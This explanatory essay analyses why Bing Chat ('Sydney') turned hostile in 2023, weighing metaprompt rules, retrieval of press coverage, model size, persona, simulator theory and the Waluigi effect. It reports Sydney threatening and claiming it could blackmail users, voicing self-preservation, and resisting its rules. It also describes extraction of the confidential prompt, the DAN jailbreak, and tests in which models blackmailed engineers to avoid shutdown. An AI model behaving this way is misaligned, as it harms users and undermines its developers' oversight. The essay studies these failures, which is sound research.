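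The rule that Sydney identifies as "Bing Search", "not an assistant", may also have contributed to the hostility. Microsoft probably meant it as branding. But fine-tuning makes chatbots polite by teaching them to write the part of an assistant, so denying that the speaker is one could have weakened the effect of that training. No one has published a test of this.

The rules certainly affected the wording of replies. The chatbot repeated parts of them to Marvin von Hagen and to Roose, and users noticed the rules' phrase "confidential and permanent" in refusals of questions that had nothing to do with permanence. The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules* (2023) reported that the chatbot also revealed its secret name, often answering questions about its origins with "I am Sydney". Microsoft had to write the name into the context to forbid it, and most of the rules used it.

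The model may have learned the name "Sydney" in training as well as from the metaprompt. If the name had come only from the metaprompt, Microsoft could have removed it by replacing "Sydney" with "Bing" throughout. But Microsoft's Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that the company was phasing the name out and that it "may still occasionally pop up". Branwen thought the model had picked up the name from sample dialogues in its training data, along with a fixed date in 2022 that appeared when the chatbot recited its instructions.

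Branwen at first doubted that the recited rules were the real metaprompt, since a model can produce text from its training and present it as its instructions. Other users objected that the recited text had changed after Microsoft updated Bing, as it would if the model were copying it from the context. Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine, though the leaked versions were probably incomplete. Parakhin said that the real metaprompt would have contained a few sample exchanges, which the published lists lacked.

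The rules in Sydney's metaprompt can explain only part of the hostility. BGR noted that similar rules guided ChatGPT, so hidden instructions alone did not set Bing Chat apart. The argument about *Avatar* also involved neither the codename nor the rules. The metaprompt can explain why questions about Sydney provoked the chatbot more readily than questions on other topics, and where some of its odd phrases came from. Microsoft could have tested how much else it explains by using Sydney's metaprompt with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March, and ChatGPT's instructions with Bing's February model. If the threats had appeared only with Sydney's metaprompt, the training would have been a minor cause.

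### Reading its own reviews

ChatGPT had no access to news about itself. Bing Chat could find articles about its own behaviour, and each hostile conversation that people published gave it more to find. Von Hagen's case shows how this worked:

1. On 9 February he posted Sydney's rules on Twitter, and Bing's search index picked the post up. Search engines now index popular social media posts within hours.
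2. When he asked the chatbot about himself on 14 February, the system searched for his name and for "Bing Chat".
3. The results entered the context beside the metaprompt. The model now had a rule that Sydney's instructions were confidential, and evidence that the person it was answering had published them.
4. It wrote a reply to suit the character in that situation, and called him a threat.
5. He posted the reply, which other users and journalists copied and discussed, so there was more text about an aggressive Sydney for Bing to find.
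6. Ben Thompson of Stratechery got hostile replies by following up von Hagen's tweet, and published his own account.

The chatbot did not need its own memory for any of this, because published reports served as one. Those reports were a biased record, since people rarely write articles about routine exchanges such as a museum recommendation.

Ars Technica (2023) ran something close to an experiment. The Reddit user mirobin, who had shown the chatbot the site's report on the leak, described two conversations. In the first, the chatbot called his source a hoax and invented article titles and links to support the claim. In the second, it was more civil and merely disagreed with the content. The site then asked two other people to present the same article, and their results confirmed his, with slight differences between sessions, so the effect did not depend on one user's account or one particular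 prompt. But nobody reported showing the chatbot an equally critical article about another product, so the test can't establish whether the chatbot was reacting to reports about itself or was generally ready to argue. And because the users supplied the article themselves, the test shows what such text did once it was in the context, not how often Bing's searches put it there.

Bing Chat sometimes found the connection by itself. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). In one, a user asked the chatbot to translate a text after removing every mention of the chatbot from it. According to the user, the chatbot worked out where the text came from and reacted anyway. Branwen reported that Bing had also begun to retrieve his own comments explaining Sydney, and he warned that anyone testing the chatbot after 16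 February had to allow for this.

It is hard to blame retrieval alone for the chatbot's hostility toward Matt O'Brien, the Associated Press reporter. WHYY placed the chatbot's complaints about past coverage at the start of the trouble, which suggests that the grievance came from search results. WFAE (2023), carrying another National Public Radio report, said that the chatbot became belligerent only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should pull the plug on it. Both accounts can be true, since the articles may have supplied the subject of the quarrel and O'Brien's question may have set it off.

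The loop also can't have started itself, because Sydney had to give a hostile reply before anyone could report one. Fortune found a complaint from November 2022, before the launch and the coverage that followed, that Sydney "became rude" after the user compared it to a robot named Sofia. Retrieval is best understood as amplifying the hostility, and it did so only in conversations that touched on the chatbot or its critics. While the product was live, a simple test would have been to ask it the same questions with search on, with search off, and with search results that described Sydney as patient and kind.

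### A larger model

Hubinger was mainly surprised by how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had fine-tuned the model in the examples he collected. He also raised what he called "the scary hypothesis", that Bing Chat might run on a larger model than ChatGPT, and that failures in which a chatbot acts as if it had aims of its own might be harder to remove from larger models. He suspected a larger model because Microsoft had said that Bing Chat was more powerful than ChatGPT. As some evidence for the hypothesis, he cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper he had written with Ethan Perez and others.

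A larger model is better at predicting text, including what a resentful or frightened character would write. It can keep such a character consistent for longer and pick up subtler hints that the text calls for one. If developers give a small and a large model the same amount of fine-tuning, the large one might retain more of this ability. On this view, training that was good enough for ChatGPT might not have been good enough for the larger model behind Bing Chat.

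Bing Chat's use of GPT-4 fits the hypothesis, although OpenAI has not disclosed that model's size. But size alone did not make the behaviour inevitable. ChatGPT began using a later version of GPT-4 in the month of the model's release, after six months of work with human feedback, and did not become known for threatening people. Hubinger claimed only that such failures are harder to remove, which is compatible with those six months of work.

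Bing Chat probably differed from ChatGPT in both size and training, so comparing only these two products cannot separate the effects of each. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to give several models of different sizes the same fine-tuning and count the hostile replies. Hubinger did not claim to have done this for Bing Chat, and he wrote that he did not know why its failures were worse than ChatGPT's.

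### A character with more life in it

Microsoft wanted Bing Chat to be different from ChatGPT. It had promised a bot that was "fun and factual", according to SiliconANGLE (2023), and the metaprompt asked for entertaining and engaging replies. Microsoft's explanation of the trouble on 15 February also referred to a deliberate tone, saying that some replies were not "in line with our designed tone".

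A chatbot with a lively character can go wrong in more ways than one with a dull character. If it expresses pleasure at a compliment, it may readily express hurt at an insult. If it expresses opinions, it can defend them against a user who is right. ChatGPT routinely denied having feelings, which was tedious but made it harder for a user like Roose to draw out emotional replies. Bing Chat was using emotional language before he brought up a shadow self.

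Parakhin wrote on Twitter that his team could make the chatbot very interesting and creative, or keep it close to its sources and free of flights of fancy, but that doing both was extremely hard. The three modes were a response to this trade-off. Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’* (2023) reported that Creative was supposed to bring back some of the opinionated flair that earlier restrictions had removed, while Microsoft kept strong limits on replies. The company evidently thought at least part of the original character was worth restoring.

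More direct testimony came three years later from Parakhin, by then chief technology officer of Shopify, in an interview for Latent Space's *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition* (2026). According to the programme's notes, he discussed why Sydney's personality "was not an accident" and what he had learned from "deliberately shaping AI character early on". This wording is the programme's, not his, but it agrees with what Microsoft did at the time.

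Microsoft gave the chatbot a personality, but that does not mean it intended the threats. Parakhin said in 2023 that the chatbot was very nice by default when his team tried to make it misbehave, and Microsoft wrote that it had not fully envisioned people using it for "social entertainment". This oversight is strange, because Microsoft had asked for entertaining replies. It suggests that the team saw charm as a way to present search results and did not expect people to spend two hours talking to the character. The sample dialogues and any instructions to raters would show what Microsoft asked for. Microsoft could also have counted hostile replies in each of the three modes. But the modes differed in their models and prompts as well as in character, so it would have had to vary these one at a time to isolate the effect of character.

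### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

Much of the affair makes sense if Microsoft gave an expressive character to a capable model whose training had not taught it to recover when a conversation went badly. The secrecy rules would then have given users a reason to argue with it, and search would have brought accounts of those arguments into later conversations. The claim about training is the least well supported part of this explanation. The table separates what Microsoft's statements and the published conversations establish from what other people reported and what remains conjecture.

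| Possible cause | Documented | Reported | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | Microsoft gave this explanation and capped conversations; some hostile exchanges were short | Parakhin's account of confused speaker labels | Length itself confused the model, beyond giving it more chances to go wrong |
| Too little RLHF | The model was an early GPT-4; Parakhin mentioned models with RLHF on 1 March | Unnamed people said that OpenAI had wanted more training before the launch | The model of 7 February had little or no RLHF |
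| Hidden rules | Microsoft confirmed the rules; phrases from them appeared in replies | The recited text changed after an update | The secrecy rules made the character defensive |
| Retrieval | The chatbot searched for von Hagen and mentioned his tweet | Two people recruited by Ars Technica got results like mirobin's | Published hostility made later replies more hostile overall |
| Model size | Microsoft called the model more powerful than ChatGPT | None | The failures were harder to remove because the model was larger |
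| Lively character | The rules asked for entertaining replies; Microsoft referred to a "designed tone" | Latent Space's notes describe the personality as deliberate | The chosen character made hostile replies more likely |

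## What had theories of language models as simulators predicted before the launch?

By the time Microsoft opened its Bing Chat preview on 7 February 2023, several researchers had argued that a language model can produce many characters but has none of its own, and that the preceding text largely determines which one appears. On this view, a chatbot that turns from helpful to hostile is still predicting text, as it was trained to do, but the conversation has come to resemble one in which a hostile character is speaking.

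Four works set out the idea of language models as simulators, or tested part of it, before the launch: an essay from September 2022, two papers from December 2022, and a long report dated 19 January 2023. Their claims can therefore be compared with what Bing Chat later did.

### The simulator and its characters

The essay *Simulators* is by Janus, a pseudonymous writer who worked on it at Conjecture, an AI safety company. People who worried about powerful AI had mostly pictured an agent, a system that chooses its actions to achieve a goal. Janus thought this picture was a rather poor fit for GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. GPT-3 would generate arguments for a position in one text and against it in the next, with no sign of preferring either. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar observation soon after GPT-3 came out, comparing it to a chameleon that could take the shape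 of many agents.

Janus used "simulator" for the trained model and "simulacra" for the characters and situations in the text it generates, because people tended to confuse the two. Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics and a simulacrum to a student taking a test. The laws of physics govern everything a student does while failing, but the failure doesn't show that the laws themselves haven't learned the material, since another student who obeys the same laws may pass. Similarly, a foolish or cruel reply reflects the character the model was writing at that moment, and a different prompt might have produced a wise or kind one.

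This claim is about how the text develops and does not require the model to contain a working copy of anyone's mind, although some readers thought it did.

Janus's central claim in "Simulators" is the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and that those agents can be as capable as the model allows or much less capable. Making a model better at prediction therefore does not make its characters kinder. If it can portray a doctor more convincingly than its predecessor could, it can probably portray a blackmailer more convincingly too.

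Characters are also short-lived. Each new word changes the text that the model reads next, so the current character influences which one follows. If the scene changes, the old character can disappear, as Sydney's declarations of love did when Kevin Roose asked about rakes.

Janus added that GPT-3 is trained to produce realistic text, not true text. It predicts what people would write, including when they would be wrong. Even when a search engine puts the correct facts in the context, the character the model simulates still determines whether the reply agrees with them or disputes them.

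Janus also complained that people kept generalizing about GPT-3 from its response to a single prompt. The essay's examples are mostly about underrated abilities, such as a model that gives a dumb answer to one prompt and a clever one to another. But the argument applies equally to manners, because a polite answer to a tester shows only that one prompt produces a polite character.

*Simulators* has two limitations as a guide to Bing Chat. It illustrates its argument with examples, but Janus ran no experiment to test it. It is also about models trained only to predict text. Janus mentions InstructGPT, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, but does not work out how fine-tuning affects the characters that developers don't want. The essay ends with a list of open questions, including how to specify and control the characters, which was the practical problem Microsoft had.

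### Guessing who wrote the text

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, made a narrower claim in December 2022 and collected evidence for it in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argued that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers roughly what a text's author believes, wants and intends, and that this inference affects what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what they write.

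Andreas demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten statements that its single author believed. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small language model on them without author labels.

Of the articles the trained model wrote, 31 percent were consistent with the first type of author, 33 percent with the second, and the remaining 36 percent only with the authors who believed everything. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but the model had learned to stay consistent within an article. Andreas found that a simple formula could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal numbers after it had read the fifth token of an article. When he set those numbers to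 the average for articles by the first type of author, the model wrote as that type 89 percent of the time.

The model in this experiment was tiny and its world was artificial. For larger models, Andreas relied on other people's work, including TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38 percent of the questions truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58 percent, and when the prompt contained conspiracy theories, it fell below 20 percent. The prompts changed only who seemed to be answering, without supplying any facts about the questions.

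One of Andreas's examples comes close to explaining the argument about *Avatar*. In it, a model is writing a sentence about the evidence that rutabagas have some property, and it randomly picks the word "sentient". Few authors believe that rutabagas are sentient, but once the word is in the text, the model has to predict what else an author who holds that belief would believe in order to continue plausibly.

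Bing Chat's false statement about the film's release could have worked the same way, since the next reply had to follow from it. One plausible continuation is an apology, which fine-tuning should make more likely. Another is a reply from a speaker who is sure of the date and thinks the other person is being difficult. Andreas described how a model might go on defending a mistake, but not how it might start insulting the person who pointed it out.

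He cautioned that current models only approximate this wider picture, and noted that even with the professor prompt, 42 percent of answers to TruthfulQA questions were wrong. He also warned that people could prompt models to simulate users with malign intentions. That warning covered deliberate misuse, but not a company's own assistant becoming malign while an ordinary customer was using it.

### The shared idea as a formula

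Both accounts treat the next piece of text as a blend of what different characters would write, weighted by how likely each character is to be speaking. If $c$ stands for a character, then

$$P(\text{next text} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{next text} \mid c, \text{context}).$$

The first factor is the probability that character $c$ is the speaker, given the context. The second is the probability that $c$ would continue with this text. Multiplying the two factors for each character and adding the results gives the model's prediction.

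Researchers were already using a version of this formula. In November 2021, Xie and Liang argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt by inferring a hidden concept that the examples share. The same reasoning applies if the model is inferring a character instead of a concept. Researchers have kept using the formula since the launch. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) writes out the same sum over hidden hypotheses, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on the same approach.

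To see how a conversation can change the speaker, suppose there are only two characters, one helpful and one hostile. At the start, the hostile one has a probability of 1 percent, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that a quarrelsome turn is three times as likely if the hostile character is speaking. By Bayes' rule, each such turn multiplies the odds by three. After $n$ quarrelsome turns,

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{context})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 3^{n}.$$

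After three turns the odds are 27 to 99, a probability of about 21 percent. After five they are 243 to 99, or about 71 percent.

| Quarrelsome turns so far | Probability that the speaker is hostile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

Both starting numbers in this example are invented, and a real model can simulate far more than two characters. The example still illustrates several points that are hard to see without it.

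The change is slow at first and then fast. Someone who sent one or two rude messages would probably see nothing wrong and might conclude that the chatbot was stable.

The number of turns matters only because of what the turns contain. Fifty exchanges about recipes would not make the hostile character more likely to appear, and would probably make it less likely. Microsoft's explanation was instead that length itself confuses the model.

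The chatbot's own replies are also evidence about what kind of character is speaking. In the *Avatar* argument, each stubborn reply made a stubborn speaker more probable, no matter how mildly the user wrote.

The example also suggests that training helps more if it changes what the model infers from a user's rudeness than if it makes the hostile character rarer at the start. Suppose training makes the hostile character a hundred times rarer at the start, 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. The hostile character then becomes the likelier speaker after nine quarrelsome turns instead of five. Now suppose training leaves the starting probability at 1 percent but teaches the model that helpful assistants often face rude users and stay calm. A user's rudeness is then weak evidence that the assistant is hostile. If each quarrelsome turn multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 3, the hostile character's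 probability is still only about 2.5 percent after five turns. This would be one reason for a developer to train on conversations that have already gone badly, which Gwern Branwen suspected Microsoft had not done.

The same arithmetic applies to good and bad turns, so enough courteous turns should bring the helpful character back. According to a later argument, known as the Waluigi effect, it is harder for the model to return to the helpful character than to leave it. The model might also commit to the most likely character instead of blending them, a possibility that *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* raises for hidden hypotheses in general. In the example, the model would then stay entirely helpful through the fourth turn and become entirely hostile at the fifth.

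The formula alone explains nothing, because probability theory allows anyone to divide the output of any text generator among imaginary characters in this way. The idea becomes a theory only with the further claim that the model keeps track of something like a speaker and uses this to generate text. Andreas's encyclopedia is evidence for that claim in a very small model, but nobody had shown it for a chatbot like Microsoft's.

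### What fine-tuning does to the characters

Everything so far applies most clearly to a base model, but Bing Chat was fine-tuned. So the question in January 2023 was whether fine-tuning removed the unwanted characters or only made them less likely.

One popular answer was that training removed a model's unwanted characters. On 26 January, twelve days before the launch, *Janus' simulators* (Alexander, 2023) explained Janus's essay and applied it to ChatGPT. Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that if developers punish a model for simulating bad characters, it will simulate good ones instead, until it "only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant" (helpful, harmless and honest). He did not think the underlying model had changed much, since he also wrote that ChatGPT covered up an alien nature it shared with its predecessors.

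Taken literally, "only ever" means the hostile character has a probability of zero. Tripling zero still gives zero, so no conversation could bring that character out, whereas a long enough quarrel could if the probability were tiny but above zero. Someone who had read this summary as exact would have expected an assistant like Bing Chat to stay in character.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues were more careful in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which is dated 19 January 2023 and went online at the start of February. They asked whether a model after RLHF is still a predictor that behaves as if it had read a very long prompt describing the speaker, or has become something else, such as an agent with its own goals. They considered the first possibility plausible but uncertain.

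They supported this with a mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues. Developers often add a penalty to RLHF for moving far from the model's original predictions. With that penalty, the training approximates Bayes' rule, where the original model supplies the starting probabilities and the raters' scores act as evidence. A strong penalty keeps the shift modest, while without any penalty the shift is unlimited. So if the result holds in practice, ordinary RLHF with a penalty makes hostile characters rarer without removing them.

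The report also points out that raters cannot choose exactly which character they get. If they reward helpful replies, the model might learn to predict a very helpful AI, but it might equally learn to predict "an AI pretending to be helpful", because both would write the same replies during training. The two would differ only in situations that the training had not covered.

Hubinger and colleagues objected to asking a predictor to play an AI, as people commonly do when they give a model a transcript with a speaker labelled "AI" and have it write that speaker's lines. They called asking a model to predict itself or another AI "highly unsafe", because the AI it predicts may not be safe. They recommended having the model predict useful work by humans instead.

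To show how easily a model can start predicting what an AI would write, they had one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models write an article about the future of AI and then complete a sentence saying who wrote it. The model named "an AI writer". They noted that the model's fine-tuning might have biased it toward calling itself an AI.

Bing Chat's metaprompt went directly against this advice by describing the speaker as a chatbot. Models learn what chatbots are like from text that includes a lot of fiction in which chatbots turn on people. But ChatGPT was also a model playing an AI, so the warning applied equally to both products, and no one could have used it to predict which would go wrong.

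The report also focused mainly on a danger that was much further off. In its main example, a researcher asks a very capable model for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe. Humans are unlikely to produce one soon, so the model might predict that the most likely author is a superintelligent AI with bad intentions, and write what that AI would write. A search chatbot that insults a user over a cinema listing is a much smaller failure, even if the reasoning behind it is similar.

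### What assistants said about themselves

In December 2022, Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Hubinger later cited for his hypothesis about size. Of the four works, only this one measured how models behaved when they spoke as an AI assistant.

The researchers wanted to test for many kinds of behaviour, and writing questions by hand is slow, so they had language models write them. Other models filtered out the poor questions, and paid workers checked the quality of the rest. This produced 154 sets of questions. The researchers tested them on models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), some before RLHF and some after varying amounts of it. Most questions had two possible answers, so random answers would score 50 percent.

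On questions about self-preservation, the smaller models without RLHF chose the self-preserving answer close to 50 percent of the time. The two largest, with 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, chose it about 60 percent of the time. More RLHF made models more likely to express a desire to avoid being shut down, which was surprising because developers use RLHF to make assistants safer.

This result changes the picture of a good assistant that bad characters could replace, because the assistant itself might say it wants to survive, as Bing Chat did to Marvin von Hagen. But 60 percent is only ten points above chance, and choosing an answer to a question about survival is very different from threatening a user. The test did not cover threats or what happens after a long argument.

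The paper's other well-known result concerned sycophancy, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) later defined as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Perez and colleagues gave the models short biographies in which imaginary users described themselves, for instance as liberal or conservative, and then asked for an opinion. In their main chart, the largest model gave the answer the user would like about 75 percent of the time before any RLHF. On questions about philosophy and about language research, the largest models agreed with the user more than 90 percent of the time.

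Sydney looks like the opposite of a sycophant, and people soon raised this as an objection. A sycophant would have accepted that the year was 2023 as soon as the user said so. If larger models are more sycophantic, and Bing Chat ran on a larger model than the ones Perez and colleagues tested, it should have agreed with its users more.

One reply is that the tests and the transcripts covered different situations. In the tests, the model had not yet said anything, and the question was usually a matter of opinion. In the *Avatar* conversation, the chatbot had already made a factual claim before the user objected. Agreeing with him would have meant contradicting its own earlier words, which were also in the context. The tests did not include a conflict between the user's view and one the model had already stated, so they don't show which it would have followed.

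Sydney was also usually polite until an argument began, and with Roose it echoed his suggestions and kept asking whether he liked it. Asking for approval this often is close to sycophancy by the later definition.

Training might also account for some of the difference. Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy depended mostly on model size, with little effect from RLHF. But a researcher who tried the same test on OpenAI's models found sycophancy in some of the fine-tuned models and none of the base models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) later showed mathematically that if flattering replies are overrepresented among high-scoring replies, training toward high scores produces more of them. A chatbot with little RLHF would then flatter less and argue more. This fits Branwen's guess about Bing Chat but supports it only weakly, because a metaprompt or sample dialogues could also make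 a chatbot argumentative.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) suggests that flattery and hostility are two strategies of a single system, which flatters people under normal conditions and becomes hostile to them when something threatens its existence. That would fit von Hagen's case, but not the *Avatar* argument, in which the user had threatened nothing.

### How much had anyone foreseen?

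The theories were right about the general kind of failure, though they were not the standard way to think about a search engine. Anyone who had read *Simulators* and Andreas in January 2023 had good reason to expect that an assistant's character could change during a conversation, depending on what both sides had written, and that better prediction would not prevent this. They would also have known that a model might express goals its makers had never given it.

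The four works predicted few details of Sydney's behaviour. The closest matches were Andreas's rutabaga example, which describes how a chatbot can get stuck defending a false statement, and the slight preference for self-preserving answers that Perez and colleagues had measured. None of the four described an assistant that accuses users of being bad people, threatens to expose them, or tells them to leave their spouses. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses self-fulfilling predictions and models that read their own output, and Janus listed self-fulfilling prophecies as an open question. Neither described a chatbot whose search engine feeds it press coverage of its own behaviour.

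The theories also gave no reason to expect more trouble from Microsoft's chatbot than from ChatGPT. Both were fine-tuned predictors playing an assistant, and the simulator idea is little help in judging how well a company has trained such a model.

None of the four works contains a dated forecast that a commercial assistant would threaten its users. Someone may have made one in a forum comment, but the people best placed to do so do not seem to have made one. Hubinger had co-written two of the four works, one of which was less than a month old, and the Bing Chat examples still surprised him.

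This also limits how much the episode supports the theories. If Bing Chat had stayed courteous for a year, a supporter could have said that fine-tuning had made the helpful character very probable, and the formula would have fitted equally well. A prediction that could fail would have required estimates of how likely a hostile character was at the start of a conversation and how much each bad turn raised the odds. None of the four works gives either estimate for any assistant.

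## Did the model mean its threats, or was it playing a character?

Bing Chat told Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and hack him, though it had no means of doing either. Readers still wanted to know whether anything inside the model corresponded to the threat, and they often asked whether the model was "misaligned". That could mean that the model had harmful intentions, so that something inside it represented a harm and steered its replies toward causing it. Or it could mean only that the chatbot behaved in ways Microsoft did not want, whether or not it intended harm.

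### What a threat reveals about the model that wrote it

Much of the argument took place in the comments on Evan Hubinger's February 2023 post, which called Bing Chat "blatantly, aggressively misaligned". One commenter objected that the literal meaning of a model's output may have nothing to do with what the model computes. A model can write that it is thinking about ways to kill someone without representing that person or any way to kill them. By the same argument, when Bing Chat said its rules mattered more than not harming Marvin von Hagen, this did not show that it would harm anyone to protect them, or even that it was internally aware of the rules.

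The transcripts give this argument some support. Bing Chat also made false claims that it remembered all its conversations and had watched Microsoft's staff through their webcams, so the grudge it expressed could have been made up too.

The commenter wanted to keep the word "misaligned" for text that hurts someone, or that the model has optimized to hurt someone. Hubinger replied that his criterion was what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. The commenter accepted that use of the word but objected to the choice of examples, arguing that a list of what Microsoft didn't want should have been mostly invented sources, because a customer who relied on one might sue. Another reply pointed out that ChatGPT also invented sources, while the threats were new.

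The behaviour was misaligned by Hubinger's criterion, since Microsoft had not wanted replies in that tone and soon restricted the product. But what Microsoft wanted can't settle whether the model meant its threats.

One commenter would have bet fairly strongly that there was no threatening intent behind the threats, but thought it overconfident to say that the words did not imply any. Nobody knew a principled way to distinguish a model that is making things up from one that is planning. On this view, "hallucination", the usual word for a model's inventions, labels the output but doesn't explain what produced it.

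Other commenters argued about how much evidence a threat provides. The relevant quantity is a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{threat} \mid \text{the speaker intends harm})}{P(\text{threat} \mid \text{the speaker does not})}.$$

A death threat from a stranger in the street is strong evidence of harmful intentions, because people who mean no harm rarely threaten to kill anyone. Actors playing villains are an exception, and a language model has also learned to write villains' lines. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with no harmful intentions would write something menacing in 50 percent of conversations like Kevin Roose's, and a model with harmful intentions would do so in 60 percent. A menacing reply would then multiply the odds of harmful intentions by only 1.2. That factor could even be below one, since a model capable of planning harm competently would have reason to hide its intentions.

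A commenter also suggested an experiment in which a user would tell Bing Chat that reading a certain actor's name would make them kill themselves, without writing the name, and would then provoke it by talking about attacks on its instructions. If the chatbot wanted to hurt the user, it could write the name. Another commenter ran about five such conversations. The chatbot never wrote the name, though in most of them it became annoyed, sometimes angry, and ended the conversation.

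This is only slight evidence against an intention to harm, because there were just five conversations and ending them early removed the opportunity to act. The result also fits a chatbot playing someone angry but not murderous. Still, it separates what the chatbot said from what it did, which is possible with almost none of the published transcripts.

According to a further comment, Microsoft might have trained the model to resist manipulation, such as commands to ignore its instructions, and the model might then have resisted honest corrections as well. In that case, its stubbornness about the date of *Avatar* was a learned tendency, and taking its words at face value would be roughly right. Alternatively, the model might have been copying the stubbornness of people in sample dialogues. Only the training record could show which explanation is correct.

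### When somebody acts on the words

How much harm a threat made in character can do depends on where the model's output goes. In February 2023, Bing Chat could only write to the user and run web searches.

Several commenters were more worried about what would happen once models had tools. One gave the example of SayCan, a Google system in which a language model proposes steps for a robot to carry out. If the model writes a harmful step, the robot may carry it out whether or not the model "meant" it. Another commenter imagined a future model that could send any request over the internet. If that model wrote that it was thinking about ways to kill the user, it would then predict what a speaker who had written this would do next, which might be to send a request that helped carry out the threat.

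In these cases the model can cause harm without having any intention beyond those of the character it is writing. The commenter who raised SayCan noted that a second model reading every plan should easily catch a plot written in plain language. But this roughly doubles the computation required, and the commenter doubted that it would stay reliable with more capable systems.

In later research at Anthropic, described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The situations were fictional, so those models may also have been playing a part. But they carried out the blackmail within the test, whereas Bing Chat had only told Lazar that it could blackmail him.

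### Acting out a familiar story

Soon after the launch, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, guessed in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* that the chatbot was probably "acting out a kind of story it's seen before". He thought this more likely than that trial and error in training had given it goals of its own, but added that acting out a story could be dangerous too. He also said that he had no access to the chatbot and was relying on tweets and articles.

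If the model was drawing on fiction about computers that turn on people, its threats should resemble the threats in such fiction more than anything it could actually do. Many of them did. It talked to Roose about stolen nuclear codes and a deadly virus, and it told The Verge that it had spied through webcams. This makes the threats poor evidence that the model had those specific plans, but it doesn't rule out intention, because people who mean harm also bluff.

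A later example shows the same borrowing more clearly. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, what made it different from other assistants. They also started its private reasoning for it, with a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example in discussions of AI takeover. They found it extremely implausible that training had given the model this goal. More likely, the model needed a secret goal to complete the sentence and supplied the best-known one. Roose invited dark wishes in much the same way when he asked about a shadow self.

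In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing, and Marks and colleagues name them among the forerunners of their own view. Under this description, or under Janus's distinction between a simulator and its characters, one can say that Sydney was angry but the model was not. Marks and colleagues also think it makes sense to discuss the beliefs and goals of a character in a story the model is writing, but riskier to attribute them to the model itself.

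This makes it easier to describe the episode without claiming too much, but like the simulator idea, it would have fitted a courteous Bing Chat equally well. A testable theory would have to predict which role a model will take up and when.

Karnofsky did not think the story explanation was very reassuring. He was disturbed that nobody, including the companies, could clearly explain the behaviour. He expected Bing Chat to become less weird, since changing a model's behaviour is straightforward, but warned that this might falsely reassure people.

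### The Waluigi effect

In early March 2023, Cleo Nardo (2023) offered a bolder theory in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which did predict which role would appear. Nardo claimed that after developers train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the model to show the exact opposite. The name comes from Nintendo's video games, in which Waluigi is the scheming counterpart of the hero Luigi. According to Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect*, a Twitter user had already applied the phrase to a discussion of Bing Chat on 20 February.

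Nardo gave three reasons, which were meant as versions of one idea.

- Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. A forum that forbids talk of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people talking about pink elephants.
- Describing a character takes a lot of information, but describing its opposite takes only a little more. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify what politeness, honesty and three other traits are, and one bit each to say whether the character has them. A model that can already write the polite, honest character needs to change only five bits to write the reverse.
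- Stories that have a hero usually have a villain with the opposite qualities.

Sydney's hidden rules fit the first of these well. A character ordered to conceal its name and obey permanent, confidential rules sounds like someone who will eventually rebel. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry on the idea, *Waluigi Effect*, cites purported screenshots in which a user asked the chatbot for a story about itself and it wrote about a Sydney who was constrained by rules and "wanted to be free".

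It is less clear what Sydney's other behaviour was the opposite of. Declaring love to a married journalist looks more like an exaggeration of being helpful, positive and engaging, as the rules asked, than the reverse. Because one can always find some trait afterwards that a behaviour reverses, researchers testing the theory would have to name the property in advance. They would then train one copy of a model to have it, leave another copy alone, and measure how much prompting each needs before it shows the opposite. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023), a reply to Nardo, predicts, contrary to Nardo, that this test would find no effect for simple properties that are already common in the training data.

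Nardo also suggested that RLHF might be making chatbots worse, and that this would explain Bing Chat. The comparison with ChatGPT counts against that, and a commenter pointed out that RLHF could hardly have been the cause if Bing Chat had received little or none of it. Users did get a rebellious character called DAN ("Do Anything Now") out of ChatGPT, which Nardo could cite in reply, but they had to paste in a long prompt written for the purpose. The man asking Bing Chat about *Avatar* had only corrected a date.

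#### Does the villain stay?

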